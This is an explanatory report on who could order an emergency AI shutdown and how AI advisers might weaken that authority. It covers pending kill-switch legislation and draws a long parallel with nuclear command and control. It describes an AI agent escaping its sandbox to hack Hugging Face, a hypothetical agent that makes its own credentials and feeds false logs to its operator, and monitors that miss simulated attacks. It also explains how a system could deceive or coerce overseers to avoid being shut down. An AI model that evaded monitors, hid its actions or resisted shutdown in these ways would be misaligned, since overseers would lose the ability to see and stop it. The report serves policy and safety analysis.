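# Could AI advisers weaken leaders' authority to order an emergency AI shutdown?

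## What is an emergency AI shutdown, and who could order one?

An emergency AI shutdown is an urgent order to stop or sharply restrict a running AI system because of the harm it is doing or may do. A company can give such an order for its own system, and a government may try to give one to a company. The technical means of carrying it out are called a kill switch, a term that covers everything from blocking one account to cutting the power to a data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares kill switches to the safety systems that halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. An AI system is harder to halt because a powerful one runs across many computers that don't share a single plug, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before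 disaster strikes* (2026).

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues imagine a case that might lead someone to order a shutdown. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent (a program that takes actions on its own) on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new login credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach, and it begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

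Suppose also that the officials who must respond get their briefing from AI tools. Their staffs use the tools to summarise incident reports, trace the intrusions and set out the government's options. Each tool is an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that informs, analyses or recommends but has no formal power to decide. Because the officials learn about the emergency largely from these tools, the tools can influence their decisions even if they are neither hostile nor faulty.

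### From the first alarm to a machine that stays off

In an emergency AI shutdown, somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular system, choose a response, give the order, carry it out, and then keep the system off. An AI adviser can be involved in all six steps.

AI already does much of the monitoring at the first step. In July 2026 AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its response procedure. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before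 the Hugging Face breach.

The rule favours stopping, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause. But half an hour is short, and a responder with thousands of lines of agent activity to read will be tempted to hand them to another AI tool. If that tool classes the alert as a false alarm, the agent keeps running. OpenAI's stated goal goes further, to "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which software would make the decision instead of advising a person.

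A false alarm warns of a danger that doesn't exist, while a missed alarm is a failure to warn of a real one. Anthropic, which also uses AI to monitor AI, has published figures on missed alarms. Its monitor was tested over ten trials on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. It never caught 20 of them, and it caught only eight in every trial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the company's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched. The detection figures come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so current monitors may do better.

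People who rely on a monitor like this are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may act on a false alarm, or overlook a danger because the machine reports nothing. With the hacking agent, they are more likely to overlook the danger, because the screens show nothing alarming for weeks.

Attribution means working out which system is responsible, who runs it and where. An AI adviser can serve as a forensic analyst at this stage, and the category it suggests affects how officials respond. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from RAND, an American research organisation that also runs crisis exercises on AI emergencies. Under this definition, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They distinguish this from misuse by a person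 and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases officials can order an owner to act. If the briefing on the hacking agent describes a criminal gang with good software, the case goes to the police and nobody considers whether to switch off a model.

An adviser probably has the most room to influence the decision when officials choose among shutdown options. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Blocking a few internet addresses or disconnecting one chip does little damage to anyone else, while disconnecting a whole data centre cuts off every other customer in the building. Someone has to list the options and estimate what each would disrupt, and a tired official will mostly consider the options on that list.

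The next step is the order itself, the only step that the law reserves for a named person. The AI adviser can still influence it, because the person who signs usually has to find that certain things have happened, and the evidence for that finding comes from the earlier steps.

Whoever has technical control carries out the shutdown. The CSET researchers call this party the intervention owner, and it may be a cloud company or network provider that had no part in building the system. Staff need to know who the intervention owner is and how to reach them, and they may rely on an AI tool to find out. The order also travels through computers, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent might compromise them.

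Keeping the system off takes longer than stopping it. Somebody must check that no copy is running elsewhere and resist pressure from customers who want their service back. The AI adviser may be reporting both that the system is off and how much has been lost so far. If it wrongly reports that the system is off, that counts as another missed alarm.

### Legal power, ability and willingness

Authority to shut down an AI system has three parts: the legal power to give the order, the ability to have it carried out, and the willingness to give it. An episode in June 2026 showed that a leader can have two of these and lack the third.

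On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government was willing to act, and it was able to because Anthropic controlled the servers running the models and complied. Its legal power to do so was doubtful. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls against access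 to an AI model. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) also called this use unprecedented.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that using a model from abroad counts as an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is also odd that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, when the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

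Of the three parts, willingness is the most exposed to an AI adviser's influence, because it depends on what a leader believes about the danger and the downsides of acting, and a briefing shapes both beliefs. The adviser can also weaken ability if staff come to depend on it to know which machines to stop and whom to call. It cannot change a statute, but it may supply the facts where a statute requires a finding of fact.

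### The ladder from monitoring to cutting the power

The June letter worked because one cooperative company could turn everything off. No such company exists for the hacking agent. The developer's license leaves it no operational control over the retrained agent or the hardware, and the firm running the agent does not know anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues wrote their paper about this kind of situation. They arrange the possible responses in a six-level table, with the least precise and most damaging at the bottom.

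| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts and credentials that no human knows of |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
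| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised; a court order could fix this, slowly |
| 5 | Forced disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one forgotten connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

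Weaknesses have begun to appear in the lower-numbered rungs in practice. The white paper cites signs that agents under test may be able to evade detection, and cases of agents acquiring and using credentials their operators didn't know about. Commercial products exist for rung 2. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs. The hacking agent had been making its own credentials, and the product can presumably block only those that are on record.

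Cutting the power becomes relevant when other measures have failed, and Colgan and colleagues see four ways for that to happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. The developer may be unable to act. The agent may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may fail to agree in time that the system is out of control. They observe that a capable system could cause all four, by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, or by falsifying the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason to. The four failures could therefore occur together because a hostile system intended them to.

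Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) summarises the legal obstacles. Grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in this kind of emergency, and their drafters did not foresee that activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually obtain a court order under existing law, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route if private firms will not act voluntarily, and they call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

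The physical obstacles are at least as great. Officials would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than the giant data centres where companies train models. Even then, cutting off grid power might not stop the machines, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

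The paper's conclusion is narrower than the phrase "cannot pull the plug" suggests. It concerns how quickly and legally officials in the United States could shut down a moderately dangerous system on hardware that someone can identify. The paper acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened the whole country. Better electricity law would also not help much if an agent could move to new machines faster than people could detect it and issue an order. But with a moderately dangerous system, an official would hesitate, because most people would want very good evidence before giving an order that may be unlawful and may not work. In the imagined emergency, that evidence comes through AI.

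### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to supply the missing legal power. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two reasons for the bill. The first is the OpenAI incident, in which the sponsors say the model GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue", escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face. The second is the June letter to Anthropic, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability.

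The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, is a bill that would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access to it, and shut it down altogether. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order companies to use that ability. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. Any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

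Before giving an order the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided they happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
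- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The past tense means that the emergency order depends on an incident that has already taken place. Some of the bill's supporters describe it instead as a power to act on a threat. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says in the sponsors' announcement that it would let the government step in when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The words "credible risk" appear in the House bill, but in the part on the graduated tools that companies might have to maintain, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup.

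How much this limits the Secretary depends on the kind of incident. The ten-death trigger comes late, but concealment can be grounds for acting earlier, since a system can hide what it is doing long before it hurts anybody. Read literally, the loss-of-control clause also covers a good deal of ordinary misbehaviour. Concealment is hard to prove, though, because the Secretary needs evidence that did not come through the monitors the system deceived. In the case of the hacking agent, an official with only the firm's logs would have no basis for a finding.

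The process moves faster once an order is issued. A company that becomes aware of a covered incident has up to 15 days to report it. After receiving an order, the company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users and confirm that it has complied. The government then verifies compliance by audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer within that time counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, but both require notice and a hearing first.

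The bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The mid-sized firm with the hacking agent would very likely fall below the revenue threshold. The developer of the underlying model would be above it, but has no way to switch the agent off. As written, the bill would therefore probably not reach the one company that could stop the agent. The Secretary could change both definitions by rule, and the bill calls for an update every year. The OpenAI incident began inside a test, and the bill does not make clear whether an agent that breaks out of a test is still within "structured testing". Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

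### What has become law

Congress has passed none of these proposals. The official record shows that the House bill was introduced in July, and Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal on 12 November, along with Senate bill S. 5417 and another House bill from Representative Tom Kean.

Three larger bills on advanced AI were also pending on 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended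 actions that harm third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By this account, the three bills focus on evaluating and blocking models, so they would be less useful than the Lieu and Moran bill to an official facing a system already at large.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". The phrase describes work towards a switch rather than a power that officials could already use.

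In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed emergency shutdown powers, but the government rejected them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers shut down dangerous systems and data centres. He called this a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment proposed "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. The government replied in September that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available abroad or others developed it there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

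That answer is stronger when the worry is a model that helps criminals write malware, because a national block leaves the model running elsewhere. It is weaker when the worry is a particular agent on machines in a British data centre, because ministers who can stop those machines can stop at least that copy. In October the government tabled its own clause, which *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes as giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. MPs were still voting on changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, according to the voting record in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (Ayes and Noes, 2026).

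At the start of December 2026, an American official who wanted to stop a running AI system would have had to ask the company, stretch a law written for another purpose, or go to court.

### Could officials misuse the power, or use it by mistake?

Public worry about AI is high enough to make shutdown powers popular. In a September poll that Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier cite in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Ibrahim, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI* (2026), objects to the power itself, arguing that the bill would give the government sweeping control over powerful AI systems and seriously harm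 competition and security.

The June letter is the best evidence for the critics, because an outsider could not easily tell whether it was an emergency measure or a punishment. The two sides disagreed about the basic facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that the Defense Secretary, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order. The government also did not publish the letter,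 as Just Security observed in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write proper standards and a defined process, since the government has shown that it will act without them. Days before the letter came, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. By that measure, the House bill is a modest improvement on an export letter. It defines the incidents, requires orders to be proportionate and obliges the Secretary to report each one to Congress, but it does not require an outside technical assessment. The officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president, the first appeal goes back to the Secretary,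 and a court becomes involved only after the system is off.

Security specialists raise a different objection. A commentary in CyberScoop calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find and use, and compares it with the Clipper Chip, the US government's attempt in the 1990s to build official access into encryption. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper design gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas under the bill the company keeps the switch and the government can only order its use. A company that hosts its own model can already turn it off. The bill would add a tested procedure for doing so quickly, and an attacker who forged an order or hijacked the procedure could take down a service that many others depend on.

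An honest mistake could cause the same damage. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) expresses this fear in its title. The bill's drafters partly accounted for the danger. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to be able to slow a system, disable one capability or switch customers to an earlier version. Feldgoise and colleagues also favour graduated measures, and would reserve the broad ones for incidents extensive enough to justify them. A graduated response makes a false alarm less damaging, but the person in charge must then judge how bad the incident is as well as whether there is one. Few officials could make that judgement about a fast-moving agent inside a few hundred networks without asking an AI system.

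## How does nuclear command keep a drastic decision with a human leader?

Nuclear command and control is the people, rules and communications through which a leader orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Governments built it for an emergency that resembles an AI shutdown in some ways. The leader learns of the danger through machines, has little time to decide, and could cause a catastrophe by choosing wrongly. The US president has held the formal power to decide since the 1940s, but the president's freedom in using it has depended heavily on how quickly a warning arrives and which options the staff have prepared.

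### Half an hour, minute by minute

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine nearer the coast may take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) works out what would have to happen in those 30 minutes. Two military commands, NORAD and US Strategic Command, do most of the early work. NORAD, run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for air and missile attacks, and Strategic Command is responsible for the US nuclear forces.

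| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and alert the warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
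| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's command centre sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
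| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The warning system uses satellites to detect a missile's heat and radars to detect the missile itself, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The president has about seven minutes to think, and the radar reports arrive during that time. In *All the King's Weapons*, a history and analysis of American launch authority, Knight-Boyle (2025) points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radars have provided their independent evidence.

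The advisers may also join too late. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the country's top military officer should all be on the call, but Blair writes that some have failed to join it during exercises and real alerts. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described a more gradual process to Knight-Boyle. In most cases, he said, officers first try to confirm the warning, then bring in increasingly senior people, and add the president if necessary. They would call the president at once only in a sudden, massive attack.

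### The president's authority and the machinery behind it

The U.S. president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the top U.S. military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

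Carrying out a nuclear order requires many people and a great deal of equipment. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that American doctrine uses "nuclear command and control" for the exercise of the president's authority and "nuclear command, control and communications" for the facilities, equipment, procedures and people that put it into effect. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 such systems. Governments have begun to rule out machines that launch missiles. Shanahan, a retired general, worries more about AI in the surrounding intelligence systems, where it could influence a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing.

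The US president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that proves who is speaking. The codes that unlock the weapons are kept in the command centres. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) explains that crews compare the order with codes in their own safes and, if they match, assume that it came from the president. The president therefore has complete legal power to order a launch but cannot carry it out without the command centres, which have the means to send an order that no president gave. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

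Officers can question an order they think is illegal. The Congressional Research Service expects this to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair was less reassured, because the Pentagon normally sends the order directly to the crews, and a senior commander who tried to cancel it would almost certainly be too late.

This arrangement grew out of the way the United States first used the bomb. In April 1945 Harry Truman, president for less than two weeks, read a memo from General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Groves assumed the United States would use the weapon, and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". In July Groves drafted the order for the attack, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. Truman could have stopped the bombing, but he did not start the process that produced the order. Knight-Boyle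 thinks Truman's exclusion from much of the planning was probably a major reason he took control of the weapons that August. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, put the rule in writing in 1948. John F. Kennedy later said he could see no logical reason for the president to have this decision, but that "History had given him this power."

### Always and never

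Nuclear weapons must always fire when the president gives a valid order and must never fire without one. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls this the "always/never rule". Specialists call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict because almost anything that makes an unauthorised launch harder also gives an authorised launch another way to fail.

Under the rule of sole authority, only the US president can order a nuclear launch. One person can decide faster than a committee, and no general can start a nuclear war on his own. But the rule does not protect against a president who is mistaken or unstable, because any launch order from the president counts as valid.

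The two-person rule requires two people to act together, so one rogue officer cannot launch a missile. On its own, it would also let one reluctant officer prevent a launch. The land-based missile force has spare crews to prevent this. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast a single "vote" for launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused, as Knight-Boyle points out.

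Coded locks, known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Hays writes that their designers slowed the process to leave room for human oversight. But a crew cut off from the people with the codes cannot fire, even if the president wants it to. The United States accepted this disadvantage very late for submarines, which are hard to reach and exist to survive an attack. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices to submarine missiles, crews kept some technical ability to launch after losing contact with their leaders, according to Knight-Boyle.

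### Orders for the day the president is dead

An enemy can disable a system of sole authority by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. In the 1950s the United States addressed this weakness through predelegation, in which the president authorised commanders in advance to act if they could not reach him or had no time to try. At a meeting in February 1956, Dwight Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. That April he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

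Broader instructions followed in 1959, and Burr (2001) published them for the first time. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, they allowed certain officers to respond with nuclear weapons if, for example, the Soviet Union fired missiles at the United States and the officers could not reach the president. These officers included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

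Eisenhower tried to keep the exception narrow. He worried that his commanders would pass the authority further down, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. The National Security Archive reports that he wanted nobody to do so without specific presidential approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also limited one provision of their instructions to Strategic Air Command, part of which appears in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The provision applied only if a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and officers had authenticated it by approved procedures, so a warning on a screen would not have been enough. Censors have removed the passage on what the commander could then do.

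Eisenhower's successors found the risks harder to accept. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968 all of Lyndon Johnson's advisers at a meeting on the orders recommended changing them, and Johnson agreed. Among other changes, he told commanders to answer a non-nuclear attack with non-nuclear forces only.

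Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents kept reducing these powers until none remained. The last formal one seems to have been NORAD's authority to use small nuclear weapons in air defence, which ended in 1992. But the files are still heavily censored, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a Clinton-era article, cited sources who said that some elements survived. Kehler said the powers were cut back because people gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better technology also made predelegation easier to give up, because commanders had less need for their own authority once satellites could detect a launch and secure lines could reach the president within minutes.

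The Soviet Union also feared an attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond, and in the 1980s it developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter. The best public account of it draws on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. When Blair learned of the system, he was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people with so much automation. Perimeter may have been operating as late as the early 1990s, but the Russian records that could settle its history remain secret.

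In principle, such arrangements also give a living leader less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation will follow even if the leader is killed. Britain's version keeps the leader's own judgement in the process by having each prime minister write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all communications. Hays notes that there is no public evidence of similar letters on American submarines.

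### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display by accident, and that the staff on duty could not tell at first that it was false. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded Brown's report with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

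The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Both also received data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there had noticed details that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches to match the display and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The officer in charge at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. The participants judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

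The sensors had been right, and the error was in the computer display that was supposed to summarise their data. Officers caught it because they could check the sensor data without using that display.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had good reason to be reassuring, but his account is consistent with the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), which mentions only the fighters and the command post for that day.

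Nobody told Carter or Brown about the warning while it was happening. When Senator Gary Hart later went to NORAD and asked why, officers told him that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. He also asked why they had been testing software on that computer, and learned that NORAD had requested a separate machine for tests but had been refused the money.

The alarm of 14 March 1980 involved two real missiles, which the Soviet Union launched from the Kurile Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the area one missile might reach appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that he had joined the conference within a minute of its start. It lasted five minutes, ending once officers had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet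 far east. Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the airborne command post started to roll at the same time.

In the early hours of 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip caused another false warning of attack. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally "000". The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Commanders stood the forces down because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June with almost identical data, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day. Some crews started their engines again,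 but this time officers dealt with the warning without calling a threat assessment conference.

One of these alarms reportedly came within a minute of reaching Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about to telephone the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

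The story may not be accurate. The National Security Archive followed Gates in dating the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the reported hour. Notes that Odom took at the time, made public in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call took place as described, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms into one. The famous story of Brzezinski alone in the dark, one minute from calling the president, is therefore weak evidence of how close the warnings came. Better evidence comes from written reports from the time, which describe alarms that duty officers resolved in about five minutes.

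Officials at the time also disagreed about what to conclude. Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed, because human judgement could override the computers' mistakes. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious tension. His point makes the speed of the corrections less reassuring, because in all these cases the officers had a working second source and little else was happening that could have made the false alerts look plausible.

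### A research rocket and the Russian briefcase

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than Norway's earlier research rockets, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, operators at the Olenegorsk radar station reported it as a possible attack. Russian officials also considered whether it was meant to blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger strike.

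The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but the operators misjudged it because they had not seen Norway's notice of the launch. Norway had written to its neighbours on 21 December, giving the dates and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. By one account the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on to the military, and by another the letter was lost in the post.

In many accounts, officers notified President Boris Yeltsin within minutes and brought him the Cheget, Russia's equivalent of the US president's nuclear briefcase. He was reportedly the first Soviet or Russian leader to activate it. If so, this alarm went further than the American ones, and further than the 1983 Soviet alarm, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported as false. But Chatham House cautions that it is unclear when Yeltsin became involved. In one version, he activated the briefcase the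 following day as a staged display of readiness. Russia did not launch. Its relations with the West were good at the time, which probably made an attack seem less plausible. Too few documents are public to show whether Yeltsin personally decided to wait.

### What is left for the president to choose

Presidents since Truman have kept the formal authority to order or refuse a launch, but staff have prepared more and more of the decision in advance. Every president can issue guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve. Military planners turn that guidance into strike options, which lawyers review. The options go into a book that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it into something a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

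A president who dislikes the prepared strike options can ask for a different one. Strategic Command can design a small new strike fairly quickly, but Knight-Boyle reports that a crisis would not leave time to plan a large one with new objectives. The president can also wait for the incoming missiles to land without ordering a strike.

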